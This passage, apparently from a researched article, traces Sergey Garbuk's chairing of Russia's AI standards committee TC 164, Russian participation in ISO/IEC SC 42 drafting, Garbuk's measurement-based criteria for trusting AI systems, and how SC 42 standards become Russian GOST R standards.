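# Sergey Garbuk and Russia's participation in the international AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

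## How Russia is represented in SC 42 and what Garbuk's post is

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee in which countries negotiate international standards for artificial intelligence. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42's standards are documents that set out agreed terms, methods or requirements. They include a vocabulary of AI (ISO/IEC 22989) and a management system standard (ISO/IEC 42001), which outside auditors can use to certify companies.

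Sergey Garbuk chairs TC 164, the Russian technical committee "Artificial Intelligence". TC 164 is Russia's mirror committee for SC 42, meaning the national counterpart that follows SC 42's work and prepares Russia's votes, comments and experts for it. Wael William Diab of the United States chairs SC 42 itself, and his term, according to ISO, runs to the end of 2027.

### Members and votes

Countries join SC 42 through a single organisation, their national body. The committee sums up its voting rule in its 2024 slides as "one country one vote". Participating members (P-members) vote on drafts, while observing members (O-members) only follow the work. Russia's national body is Rosstandart, the federal standards agency. ISO lists it as "GOST R", which is also the Russian name for a national standard.

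Each member's vote counts for less now that the committee has grown. Diab (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a standards conference in Montreux, counted 22 P-members in March 2019. Five and a half years later there were at least 40, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), which elsewhere gives 45. A country that wants more influence than its single vote provides has to write text and persuade other delegations.

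Working groups write the standards. SC 42 has five of its own: foundational standards, data, trustworthiness (its term for the properties that justify relying on an AI system), use cases, and computational approaches. It also shares joint groups with other committees, for instance on testing and health informatics. The full committee meets twice a year, and the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat.

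### The path of a draft

National bodies decide whether a project starts, individual experts write the text, and national bodies then decide whether it is good enough. The table follows the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30, Stages of development of standard*, which India's mirror committee uses to explain the process to its volunteers.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
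| New work item proposal (NP) | Members decide whether to start the project | National bodies, by vote |
| Working draft (WD) | A working group writes the text under a project editor | Experts registered in the group |
| Committee draft (CD) | Members comment and vote on the text | National bodies, through their mirror committees |
| Draft International Standard (DIS) | Members comment and vote again | National bodies, through their mirror committees |
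| Final draft (FDIS) | Members give formal approval | National bodies |
| Publication | The standard goes on sale | ISO and IEC |

Technical reports and technical specifications, which carry less weight than a full standard, go from the committee draft to their own ballot (DTR or DTS).

This process takes years. In March 2024, Andrei Ignatev of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, presented the official timetables of some current SC 42 projects in slides that Moscow State University (2024) put online. SC 42 had registered ISO/IEC 42105, its guidance on human oversight of AI systems, in August 2023. The timetable set the committee draft for September 2024, the DIS for March 2025 and publication for April 2026, with a final deadline of August 2026, three years after registration. For ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, the DIS ballot opened on 1 February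 2024 and was due to close on 25 April, which gave mirror committees only twelve weeks to read a near-final text, collect their members' objections and settle a national position.

Specialists also cannot help draft a standard just by volunteering. In its list of projects, the Bureau of Indian Standards marks several volunteers as not yet members of the Indian mirror committee or of the SC 42 working group. If Russia works the same way, its mirror committee has a say in who drafts standards as well as in how the country votes.

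### Russia in SC 42 before TC 164

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at its annual plenary in Vladivostok, Russia, in the first week of October 2017. The Russian National Committee hosted the meeting, which more than 80 experts from 18 countries attended, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Resolution 12 established the committee and appointed Diab as chair, subject to approval by the management boards of ISO and IEC. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021), SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the approvals were complete in May, after the committee had added societal concerns to its programme.

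The Vladivostok venue is weak evidence of Russian influence over SC 42. JTC 1 credits no country with the idea for the committee in its account of the meeting, and the United States received both the chair and the secretariat.

Russia's membership is better evidence of early involvement. Diab listed Russia among SC 42's 22 P-members in March 2019, four months before Garbuk's committee, TC 164, existed. Any positions Russia took in SC 42's first year must therefore have come from somewhere else, though it is unclear where.

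Nikita Utkin, the chair of another Russian committee, TC 194 "Cyber-Physical Systems", was also interested in AI standards after Garbuk's appointment. He managed standardisation at a centre of Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, and lectured there in English on 28 November 2019 about ISO's AI standards and the challenge they posed for Russia that year. Skoltech's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization* (2019) announces the lecture as the first seminar in a series. It doesn't mention any role for Utkin in SC 42, so the lecture is a sign of wider Russian interest rather than evidence that he was Garbuk's predecessor.

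### TC 164 and the Russian chain

Rosstandart founded TC 164 on 25 July 2019 by order No. 1732. TC 164's *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), the slides from the committee's first meeting on 6 August, summarizes the order. Rosstandart appointed Garbuk, then at HSE, as chair. A. A. Lobunov of the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, became executive secretary, and the Russian Venture Company, a state investment company, took on the secretariat. TC 164 was to take part in SC 42 with the right to vote and perform the functions of Russia's permanent national body there. In Russia it was to coordinate with nine other technical committees, including those for cryptography, biometrics and health informatics, and Utkin's committee on cyber-physical systems.

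Strictly, Russia's "national body" is Rosstandart, which ISO lists as the Russian member. TC 164 has no membership of its own. The order gave the committee the daily work of the membership, which stays with the agency. This reading fits Ignatev's slides at Moscow State University, in which Rosstandart and its Institute of Standardization give TC 164 methodological guidance and monitor and control its work. Russian experts therefore raise objections to clauses in a draft, TC 164 turns those objections into a national position, and Russia votes in Rosstandart's name. It is unclear whether Rosstandart has ever changed a position that TC 164 reached.

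The same expert can also work one level down, in an SC 42 working group, where experts draft text but do not cast national votes. By its first meeting, TC 164 had assembled 52 experts for this purpose from universities, research institutes, companies, non-profit organisations and federal agencies, including some independent experts. This figure counts the people available for SC 42 projects, not how many went on to draft anything. SC 42 as a whole reported more than 800 individual experts in 2024.

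TC 164 began with a structure similar to SC 42's. Its working groups on foundational standards, big data, the quality of AI systems and applied technologies had obvious counterparts in SC 42. A fifth group, on AI in education, had no obvious counterpart, although its reading list included SC 42's overview of computational approaches. The plan for 2021 was to turn the first three groups into subcommittees and create more for sectors such as medicine, transport and security.

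*IIS leaders and employees participated in the meeting of the Data Subcommittee* (2021) reports that by December 2021 TC 164 had a data subcommittee, which discussed national and international work on big data. The report comes from the Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research organisation whose board chairman, Yuri Hohlov, heads the subcommittee. At an online meeting on 3 March 2022, TC 164 decided to close its groups on foundational standards, quality, applied technologies and education, leaving subcommittees for health care, data and transport. Only data matches one of SC 42's five working groups, though health care gained a counterpart later that year, when SC 42 set up a joint group with ISO's health informatics committee. TC 164 no longer had a standing group for foundational standards or trustworthiness, the areas in which SC 42 writes its most general documents. Russian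 comments on those drafts presumably had to come from the committee as a whole or from experts who volunteered.

### The plenary that Moscow did not host

Russia also hoped to host a meeting of SC 42. The closing slides of TC 164's first meeting are titled "Meeting of the subcommittee SC 42 'Artificial Intelligence' in Russia" and include a list of plenaries that ends with April 2021 and three question marks. On 18 December 2020, SC 42's page on the ISO website listed a meeting in Moscow for October 2021, marked as provisional.

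SC 42 met online for its October 2021 plenary, by count its eighth. Its fifth to ninth plenaries were all virtual because of the pandemic, according to the committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022). More than 260 people from 50 countries took part in the October meeting, according to Price's IEC article *Growing AI standards committee concludes plenary*, which does not mention Moscow.

There is little reason to think the Moscow meeting moved online for political reasons. It took place four months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and of the six venues that ISO listed provisionally in December 2020, only Vienna kept its slot, in October 2023. The meetings planned for Paris, Salerno and Sydney also went online, and in spring 2023 the committee met in Berlin instead of Tel Aviv. When SC 42 returned to meeting in person, its first three venues were Berlin, Vienna and Seoul.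 SC 42 wrote in its 2024 plan that it had rechecked its pre-pandemic hosting commitments and adjusted the schedule, but it did not name the hosts it had dropped or moved.

### Garbuk's posts

The chair of TC 164 runs a committee that deals mostly with Russian matters. The meeting of 3 March 2022, described in the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (2022), is a fair example. Garbuk put forward the main item, a proposal to bring the committee's composition and structure into line with GOST R 1.1-2020, the Russian standard on technical committees. The members then discussed the national programme of AI standards for 2021–2024. They heard reports on health care, data, transport and education, and one company's proposal to set a procedure for admitting new members and to circulate the voting records on draft national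 standards. The institute's account does not mention SC 42.

Garbuk has remained chair of TC 164 while his main job has changed. The Russian Standardization Institute (2025) introduced him as the committee's chair on 25 March 2025, when he presented his research on managing the quality of AI systems to a working group of its scientific and technical council. By 11 December 2025 he was acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information, and he moderated the AI section of a standards conference there that day. He was also chairman of "TC 164/ITC 566", according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025). ITC 566, or MTK 566 in Russian, is the interstate AI committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States.

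That is the latest public confirmation of his posts. TC 164 was still active in 2026. It submitted GOST R 72514, a national standard on AI impact assessment that took effect on 1 May, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*. No report of a new chair has appeared, nor has any 2026 document naming Garbuk as chair.

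The evidence on Garbuk's position inside SC 42 is uneven, but it is good on who edited the standards. SC 42's business plans of 2021 and 2022 name its past and current project editors and their countries. The current editors in September 2022 came from 13 countries, including China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. No current or earlier editor was Russian, and neither was any working group convenor, so Garbuk had not edited an SC 42 standard by that date.

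Russia made at least one proposal of its own. In its 2021 plan, SC 42 noted that it had referred a "GOST-R medical AI proposal" to a group of several ISO and IEC committees, which was to draw suitable projects from it. The entry names only the national body, so it is unclear whether Garbuk was involved.

Delegations are harder to check because ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login. Garbuk's documented post is chair of the Russian mirror committee. He may well have led a Russian delegation to a plenary, as the chair of a mirror committee plausibly would, but the Russian announcements that give his titles do not call him head of delegation.

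## What Russian experts brought to SC 42's work on trustworthiness and terminology

Before he became chair of TC 164, Garbuk had a theory of when people should trust an AI system. He wanted testers to measure how well the system does its task and, where possible, compare it with a qualified person doing the same task. SC 42's trustworthiness group was working on the same question, and Russian experts took part in work on many of the committee's drafts. But no public document links a passage in an SC 42 standard to Garbuk or any other Russian expert, so Russian influence on the texts remains unproven.

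### Garbuk's conditions of trust

*Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness* (Garbuk 2018), a conference paper, contains an early version of the theory. It proposes a separate discipline, "Applied Intellimetry", for measuring the function and quality of intelligent systems. Garbuk set out a fuller version in his slides for TC 164's first meeting in August 2019. There he names three obstacles to the use of AI, which are lack of trust, the difficulty of measuring systems, and the difficulty of connecting them to each other. He argues that people distrust AI because nobody guarantees its quality, its reasoning is opaque, and it is open to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. This distrust limits its use in medical diagnosis, driverless transport and security, where errors can kill people.

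A system earns trust, according to the slides, if it meets three conditions:

1. **Functionality.** Its ability at a specific task exceeds a set threshold, for example the ability of a qualified human operator.
2. **Safety.** It creates no unacceptable threats to users, third parties or the environment.
3. **Predictability.** It meets the first two conditions with a given probability in all possible conditions of use.

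The third condition contains the other two, so a single expression can cover all of them. The slides have no formula, and the notation here is not Garbuk's:

P( F(c) ≥ F₀ and H(c) ≤ H₀ ) ≥ p, for every c in C

C is the set of all possible conditions of use, and c is one of them, such as driving in snow. F(c) is the system's performance in that condition, and F₀ is the threshold. H(c) is the threat the system creates, and H₀ is the highest acceptable level. p is the required probability.

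The words "for every" make this a demanding standard. A driverless car that fails only in snow might perform very well on average over the year, but it would not meet the condition. Nobody can list every condition a car will meet on an open street, and Garbuk gives neither a value for p nor a method for choosing C. He set TC 164's working group the more modest task of standardising ways to confirm that a system behaves predictably under certain conditions of use.

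### The human-operator test

In the test diagrammed in Garbuk's slides, a tester gives the same data to a qualified operator and to the AI system, scores both, and checks the system's results against the operator's and against the quality requirements. If the system meets the requirements, it receives a certificate. Garbuk's slide on American experience describes industry standards that also compare AI with a threshold, including human ability.

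Airport security is a suitable example because in 2019 TC 164 was planning a standard for measuring how well software recognises prohibited items in X-ray images. All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester shows an experienced screener and the system the same 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a prohibited item.

| | Screener | System |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited items found, of 200 | 170 (85%) | 180 (90%) |
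| Harmless bags wrongly flagged, of 800 | 40 (5%) | 32 (4%) |

The system does better on both counts, so it is certified. But its lead in finding prohibited items could be due to chance. If the screener's errors and the system's are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +11.5 percentage points, so the system may be slightly worse than the screener at finding them. A larger test would narrow that interval.

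A larger test would not help if the images were of the wrong kind. Suppose that all 1,000 came from lightly packed summer bags, and that in dense winter bags the system finds only 60% of prohibited items while the screener still finds 85%. If a tenth of all prohibited items are in dense bags, the system's overall rate is 87%, which is still higher than the screener's despite the failure on dense bags. If three tenths are, the rate falls to 81%, below the screener's, and the certificate is wrong. The system fails Garbuk's condition in both cases, but the test will show this only if the tester thought to include winter bags.

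Adversarial inputs cause a different problem. A smuggler can try several ways of packing a knife until the system misses it, and a sample of ordinary luggage contains no such attempts. The human screener might well spot the same knife, so equal scores on ordinary bags don't imply equal resistance to attack. Garbuk evidently saw this, since his slides list plans for separate standards for assessing how well neural networks withstand adversarial attacks.

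The test also needs a person who is good at the task. Garbuk's slides distinguish systems that replace an operator from systems that process data people handle badly, for instance because it has too many dimensions or does not correspond to any human sense. If an engineer could foresee 5% of engine failures from thousands of sensor readings (again an invented figure), software that foresaw 6% from the same readings would beat the engineer but still be almost useless. The threshold would have to be based on something else, such as how many failures an airline can tolerate. Garbuk's first condition allows for this, because the human operator is only his example of a threshold, but he does not explain in the slides how to set another one.

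Even where the comparison works, it mainly establishes functionality. A system can make fewer errors than a person and still be less safe if its errors are worse.

### Quality and trustworthiness

SC 42's 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An advisory group called AG 7 proposed the same wording as a common definition for the whole of JTC 1, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

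Garbuk and SC 42 agree that claims of trustworthiness must be checkable, but they differ on whose expectations count. The SC 42 report defines stakeholders to include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. Garbuk's slides take their definition of quality from ISO 9000, the ISO standard on quality management terms, as the degree to which a system's significant characteristics meet the consumer's requirements for a specific task. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the consumer is the hospital. Garbuk's approach accounts for patients through the safety condition and any requirements the hospital sets on their behalf. SC 42's definition includes the patients' own expectations, for instance about privacy.

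The SC 42 report gives twelve examples of characteristics of trustworthiness, including quality, reliability, security, privacy, accountability and transparency. Garbuk's slides instead make trust characteristics one part of quality, alongside functional and safety characteristics. The next slide treats "quality" and "trusted" systems as the same thing, so the slides do not use the two words consistently.

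TC 164 made the same choice of words when it named its counterpart to SC 42's "Trustworthiness" group "Quality of AI systems". A literal Russian translation was available, since the slides use one elsewhere for the SC 42 group's name. The TC 164 group still read SC 42's drafts on bias, robustness, risk management and ethical concerns. But its own tasks fit the new name, because they all concerned procedures for confirming that a system performs well, safely and predictably, and none concerned accountability or transparency.

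This emphasis is a weakness where people do a task competently but unfairly. A system that sorts job applications could pass the human-operator test by matching an experienced recruiter who favours men. The SC 42 report treats fairness as part of trustworthiness for systems based on machine learning. Garbuk could address this by counting discrimination as an unacceptable threat, but comparing the system with the recruiter would not detect it.

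In his slides, Garbuk also contrasts the test with trusting a system because its developers worked in a transparent, explainable, controllable and robust way. His example is IBM's August 2018 proposal that AI companies publish a "supplier's declaration of conformity" for their systems. His preference for results is appealing because a developer can document everything and still sell a poor product. But a test covers only the conditions the tester includes. A reviewer who knows where the training images came from might notice the missing winter bags before airport staff do.

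SC 42's report covers both approaches. It discusses transparency, explainability and controllability as ways to establish trust, and it has sections on testing, adversarial attacks and predictability. It sets no pass mark, because levels of trustworthiness are outside its scope. An auditor could not rely on this report alone to issue the kind of certificate Garbuk wanted, which would be for a particular task.

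### How Garbuk's account changed

Garbuk (2020) argued in *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence* that the history of the word "trust" in the human sciences limits how far it can apply to AI, and that ignoring those limits could be dangerous in critical tasks. That is a reason to prefer "quality", although he published the paper a year after TC 164 had named its group.

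His later work focuses on unrepresentative test data. Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin (2024), in *Метрологическая модель процесса оценивания функциональных характеристик систем искусственного интеллекта*, treat a test data set as a measuring instrument. A data set without winter bags gives a wrong detection rate, much as a faulty scale gives wrong weights. The size of the measurement error depends on how representative the data are. The paper proposes three kinds of measurement model. One uses reference data sets, another uses an assessment of how representative the data are, and the third uses reference machine learning algorithms.

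This leaves open which conditions a tester should vary. Garbuk (2025), in *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems*, proposes breaking intelligence into elementary functions, following the structure of human intelligence, and setting common requirements for varying the test conditions within each class. The theory therefore still draws on people, but it now uses the structure of human intelligence to help design the test, whereas in 2019 it used a person's performance as the pass mark.

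In his March 2025 talk, Garbuk said his aim was to produce representative estimates of quality and objective decisions about whether a system is fit for use in given operating conditions. This aim is close to the predictability condition of 2019. According to the Russian Standardization Institute, Russia's programme of AI standards up to 2030 already included the main results, so his ideas have a documented influence on Russian standardisation, regardless of their effect in SC 42.

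The clearest change in Garbuk's idea of quality came in a review, *Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Computer Vision Systems*. In it, Sharova and Garbuk (2026) warn that high accuracy does not guarantee good performance once the data, the equipment or the way people use the system changes. They also include explainability, which Garbuk had associated with the rival approach in 2019, and users' trust among the things to evaluate. His idea of quality now covers more of what SC 42 calls trustworthiness, though it still depends on measuring a system under stated conditions.

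Andrei Ignatev, another Russian expert, took the emphasis on function further. In 2024 slides that Moscow State University put online, he traces four kinds of threat to failures of "functional correctness": physical harm, breaches of information security, breaches of ethical norms and uncertain product performance. The ethical category fits badly, because a surveillance system can work exactly as its makers intended and still be unethical.

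SC 42 has since taken up several projects close to Garbuk's interests. At its Seoul meeting, it agreed to ballot a proposed standard on measuring performance in classification and similar tasks, with nominated editors from China and the United States, and a proposal on measuring uncertainty, with a German editor, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Six months later, it agreed to ballot a proposal on assessing reliability, with an Indian editor, over objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) also name a Canadian as editor of ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems. Measuring performance is ordinary practice in machine learning, so the similarity is not evidence that any of these projects came from Garbuk.

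### The vocabulary standard

ISO/IEC 22989 sets out the concepts and terms that SC 42's other standards can build on. SC 42 published it in July 2022, and ISO recommends using it to develop other standards and to help people with different interests communicate. Diab, SC 42's chair, said in an ANSI interview, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), that common terms are needed because even technologists from different fields often misunderstand each other.

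*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a web page that collects definitions from several standards, gives two SC 42 definitions of autonomy. The 2020 trustworthiness report defines an autonomous system as one that follows its own rules as a result of self-learning. The later ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as one that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A driverless taxi that has learned to drive from data might be autonomous under the first definition, but it would not be under the second if it could only take passengers where they asked to go, within a fixed area. A regulator who used the second definition in a law on autonomous systems would leave out many machines that most people call autonomous.

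TC 164 had a good opportunity to comment on ISO/IEC 22989, which was still a working draft when the Russian committee first met. The standard was first on the document list of TC 164's group on foundational standards, whose first task was to standardise terminology. ANSI says 35 countries later voted on the Draft International Standard, but does not list them. No Russian comments on the text or proposals for it are public. TC 164 closed the foundational group in March 2022, four months before the standard was published.

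SC 42 then began to revise the vocabulary. It planned to publish a first amendment, with a German editor, in October 2026. In 2024 it also agreed to vote on a separate part on health care terms and nominated an editor from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It planned an expert review of the whole standard about 18 months before ISO's formal review in 2027. Russian experts could have proposed changes through any of these, but there is no public sign that they did.

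### Drafts with Russian participation

The best figure for Russian participation is from 2022. Russian experts took part that year in developing 23 SC 42 drafts, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*, which draws on TC 164's annual report. The experts came from five institutions:

- the Institute of the Information Society
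- Moscow State University
- LETI, an electrotechnical university in St. Petersburg
- the Russian Academy of Sciences' philosophy and law institute in the Urals
- Volgograd State University

HSE, where Garbuk worked when he became chair, is not on the list, so the figure is not evidence that he worked on the drafts himself.

Russian experts were involved in 23 drafts in 2022. That would have been most of SC 42's programme if the committee had about as many standards in development then as in March 2024, when Ignatev counted 31. But the institute does not name the drafts or describe what the experts contributed, and taking part could mean writing a chapter or just reading the text. No comparable count for another year is public. Showing that the experts influenced a draft would require a Russian comment, the editor's decision to accept it and the resulting change in the text.

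Russian work on data is easier to identify. In *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы*, Hohlov (2020) reports continuing work on ISO/IEC 24668, on big data analytics management, and in a temporary SC 42 group on data for AI. Hohlov's data subcommittee in TC 164 was also helping with ISO/IEC TR 20547-1, a technical report on big data architecture, and starting on the first four parts of ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality. Part 1 covers terminology, so the subcommittee's work on it is the best-documented Russian involvement in SC 42's vocabulary.

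The subcommittee's secretary, Sergei Afanasyev, told a meeting in December 2021 that preparing the Russian and international series in parallel meant "we can influence the content of the international series". Alexander Bogdanov and Nadezhda Shchegoleva of the Institute of the Information Society also gave presentations on the drafts there. This suggests serious work, but Afanasyev was describing an opportunity, and no adopted change can be traced to the group.

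By June 2024 the Russian experts were also considering a national standard to supplement the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Andrey Khramtsovsky reported to a TC 164 seminar on the progress of ISO/IEC 5259-1 and on a modified Russian version. The participants concluded that Russia should develop the supplementary standard, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS experts took part in the meeting of the Scientific Seminar* (2024). They apparently thought the series lacked something, but it is unclear whether anyone had asked SC 42 to include it.

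There is also one clear case of a Russian position on a new project. In December 2021 the data subcommittee recommended that Rosstandart vote to start work on a life cycle framework for AI data. SC 42 developed such a standard, ISO/IEC 8183. It is not on record whether Rosstandart followed the advice, and its vote would have been one among many.

No Russian appears among the editors at the later meetings either. In October 2024 SC 42 renewed 27 editing appointments, held by people from 12 other countries. The 34 resolutions from that meeting record six objections by the United Kingdom and no objection or abstention by Russia, but they do not show whether Russia agreed with the majority or was absent. The medical AI proposal that SC 42 noted in 2021 is still the only known Russian proposal for new work, and no published standard can be traced to it.

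## How SC 42's standards become Russian standards

Russian influence on SC 42's texts is hard to trace. It is much easier to see which Russian standards are based on SC 42's texts, because the number on a Russian standard usually shows whether it came from ISO.

TC 164 produces standards by adopting an international text unchanged, adopting it with changes, or having a Russian institution write a new one. Standards bodies mark an unchanged adoption "IDT", for identical, and a changed one "MOD", for modified.

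### How to read the number

Russia's quality management standard, *GOST R ISO 9001-2015*, is an example of identical adoption from outside AI. Its cover has ISO's number directly after "GOST R", the original English title and the mark IDT. The foreword names the institute that prepared the text from an authentic Russian translation. AI standards follow similar conventions:

| Form of the number | What it usually means | Example |
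|---|---|---|
| "GOST R ISO/IEC" and ISO's number | Adopted unchanged | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| A Russian number, a slash and the number of an ISO report | Adopted technical report | GOST R 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021, on the robustness of neural networks |
| A Russian number with ISO's number in brackets | Adopted with changes | GOST R 71539-2024 (ISO/IEC 5338:2023), on the life cycle of AI systems |
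| A Russian number alone | Written in Russia | GOST R 59277-2020, on the classification of AI systems |

The example with a slash comes from docs.cntd.ru's *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022* (2022), and the one with brackets comes from Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71539-2024* (2024), an entry in a Russian catalogue of standards.

Gostinfo's catalogue lists standards under both a short and a full number. The short one leaves out the part in brackets, so "GOST R 71539-2024" can be mistaken for a text written in Russia. The catalogue also has a field for the ISO standard whose requirements a Russian one contains. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71540-2024* (2024), on knowledge engineering, lists ISO/IEC 5392:2024 in that field.

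### Legal force

A GOST R is normally voluntary. Under Russia's 2015 law on standardisation, it can become binding if legislation refers to it or if a manufacturer publicly claims that its product complies. A customer can also require compliance in a contract.

Standards can also be a basis for certification. In his slides *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ*, Vladimir Los of the Russian State University for the Humanities quotes the legal definition of certification as confirmation that something meets technical regulations, standardisation documents or the terms of a contract. Los put a question mark after "certification body", presumably because it was unclear who would certify AI. Garbuk's proposed certificates would need such a body as well as a standard.

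Buyers may give developers more reason to comply with the standards than the law does. In Yakov Shpunt's ComNews article *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии*, Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, predicted that the people who fund AI systems or decide to introduce them would require compliance. He doubted that the paperwork would increase doctors' or patients' trust in the systems.

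A preliminary national standard (PNST) goes through the same committee but expires after a limited time. It is meant to let users try the rules before Rosstandart decides whether to make them a permanent GOST R. One document in Ignatev's slides at Moscow State University expires on 1 January 2027.

An expiry date is useful in AI because a standard can be out of date almost as soon as it is published. Krylov complained that ten final drafts from TC 164, seven of them on medical technology, were out of date. He said they assumed an AI system is a model trained in isolation on labelled examples, when developers were already adapting large pretrained models to new tasks. Other experts in the article suggested revising AI standards every three to five years, or as often as once or twice a year.

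### From ISO/IEC 42005 to GOST R 72514

One example of an adoption is ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing the impact of AI systems. Once it was ready in 2025, the Institute of the Information Society translated it and developed a Russian standard from the translation. TC 164 submitted that standard, and Rosstandart had published it as GOST R 72514-2026 by mid-March 2026. It took effect on 1 May.

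TC 164's members had probably reviewed the draft before then. According to Shpunt, the committee sent two earlier drafts, on cognitive information technologies, to its members for expert review. The institute that translated the draft is a member, so it could have reviewed its own translation.

The Russian version came into force at most sixteen months after the original was published, compared with two and a half years for the vocabulary standard.

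The standard's number lacks the "ISO/IEC" that marks an identical adoption, so TC 164 probably made changes. Judging by the institute's list of contents, the translators seem to have made a minor change, replacing a reference to an international standard where a suitable Russian one existed. Appendix A explains how to use the standard with GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, the Russian version of the management system standard, while Appendix B still refers to ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, by its international number. It is unclear whether the translators also changed any of the guidance.

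The standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It gives guidelines on how to assess an AI system's effects on people and social groups, at which stages of the system's life to assess them, and what to record. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications, for example, would have to consider the applicants the system rejects as well as the staff who use it. The appendices contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample form for recording the assessment.

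Adopting this text widened the range of Russian AI standards. An impact assessment starts with the people a system affects, whereas Garbuk's 2019 definition of quality started with the consumer, which here would be the bank.

A second adopted standard, GOST R 72515-2026, took effect on the same day. It sets out a taxonomy of the information that makes AI systems transparent, divided into context, system, model and data set. Its developers worked from their own translation of ISO/IEC 12792:2025, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). The standard also covers a topic that was missing from the tasks of TC 164's quality group in 2019.

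The translators knew SC 42's work firsthand, since experts from both institutions had worked on its drafts. Even if their comments changed nothing, the experience probably made the resulting standards easier to translate and explain in Russia.

### The Russian vocabulary

GOST R 71476-2024 is Russia's version of ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard. Moscow State University and the Institute of the Information Society developed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024). Its full number includes the ISO number in brackets, which usually indicates that a standard was adopted with changes.

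The changes are probably limited. The summary in the Russian catalogue is almost a word-for-word translation of ISO's, and the Russian text is 62 pages long, compared with 60 for the original. But changing a few words can alter a definition, and neither the brackets nor the catalogue shows whether any definitions changed.

Many other countries adopted the vocabulary unchanged. An Irish standards shop's entry for *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* lists identical versions from Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and several European countries. Engineers in these countries can assume they use the same definitions, but a Russian engineer has to check whether the Russian definitions match.

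A changed definition would also affect other Russian standards. GOST R 71539, on the life cycle, refers to GOST R 71476 for some of its AI-specific processes. The knowledge engineering standard also refers to GOST R 71476, as does the first part of the Russian data quality series, which Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71484.1-2024* (2024) traces to ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024. If TC 164 had changed the definition of autonomy, for example, a Russian developer and a foreign partner could follow the same life cycle standard and still disagree about which systems are autonomous.

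Russian documents for buyers also depend on these adoptions. GOST R 71752-2024 covers terms of reference, the document in which a customer tells a contractor what to build. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71752-2024* (2024) lists the standard's required references, which include the Russian versions of SC 42's vocabulary, life cycle and knowledge engineering standards, as well as older Russian standards.

### Standards written in Russia

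TC 164 chose to write its own standards on two basic subjects, ways of ensuring trust in AI systems (GOST R 59276) and the classification of AI systems (GOST R 59277). According to slides from TC 164's first meeting in August 2019, a certification research institute was responsible for both, with a deadline of December 2020.

The classification standard has a number that fits that date, GOST R 59277-2020, but it took effect on 1 March 2021. The All-Russian Research Institute of Certification, which had also helped translate ISO 9001, developed it with a company called TVportal. The standard sets out how to sort AI systems by their main features, partly to help decide which standards to write next. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 59277-2020* (2020) lists no ISO source for the text, although its references include a Russian version of an older ISO/IEC report.

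The decision on trust is more surprising, because SC 42 was already writing a report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 24028. TC 164's slides also listed that report, as due the same month. TC 164 therefore planned a Russian text before the international one was finished. Russian experts may have disliked the drafts, but no public document records this.

The SC 42 report is a survey and, as ISO notes, does not set levels of trustworthiness. GOST R 59276 is a full national standard, so more specific standards can require its use. The Bureau of Indian Standards simply adopted the SC 42 report unchanged.

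Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine lists the Russian standards GOST R 59276 and GOST R 59277 as required references in its draft standard on the ethics of AI in health care, which Ignatev presented in March 2024.

The draft also requires specialists in the relevant field to take part in developing any system intended for medical staff. SC 42's closest project at the time was ISO/IEC TS 22443, on societal and ethical concerns, which the committee had registered as guidance for AI in general. A supplier could presumably follow such guidance by consulting a few doctors about a finished product, but under the Russian draft doctors would have to take part earlier. The Russian rule would, however, bind only suppliers who chose to comply or had to under a law or contract.

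### Garbuk's plan and the proportions

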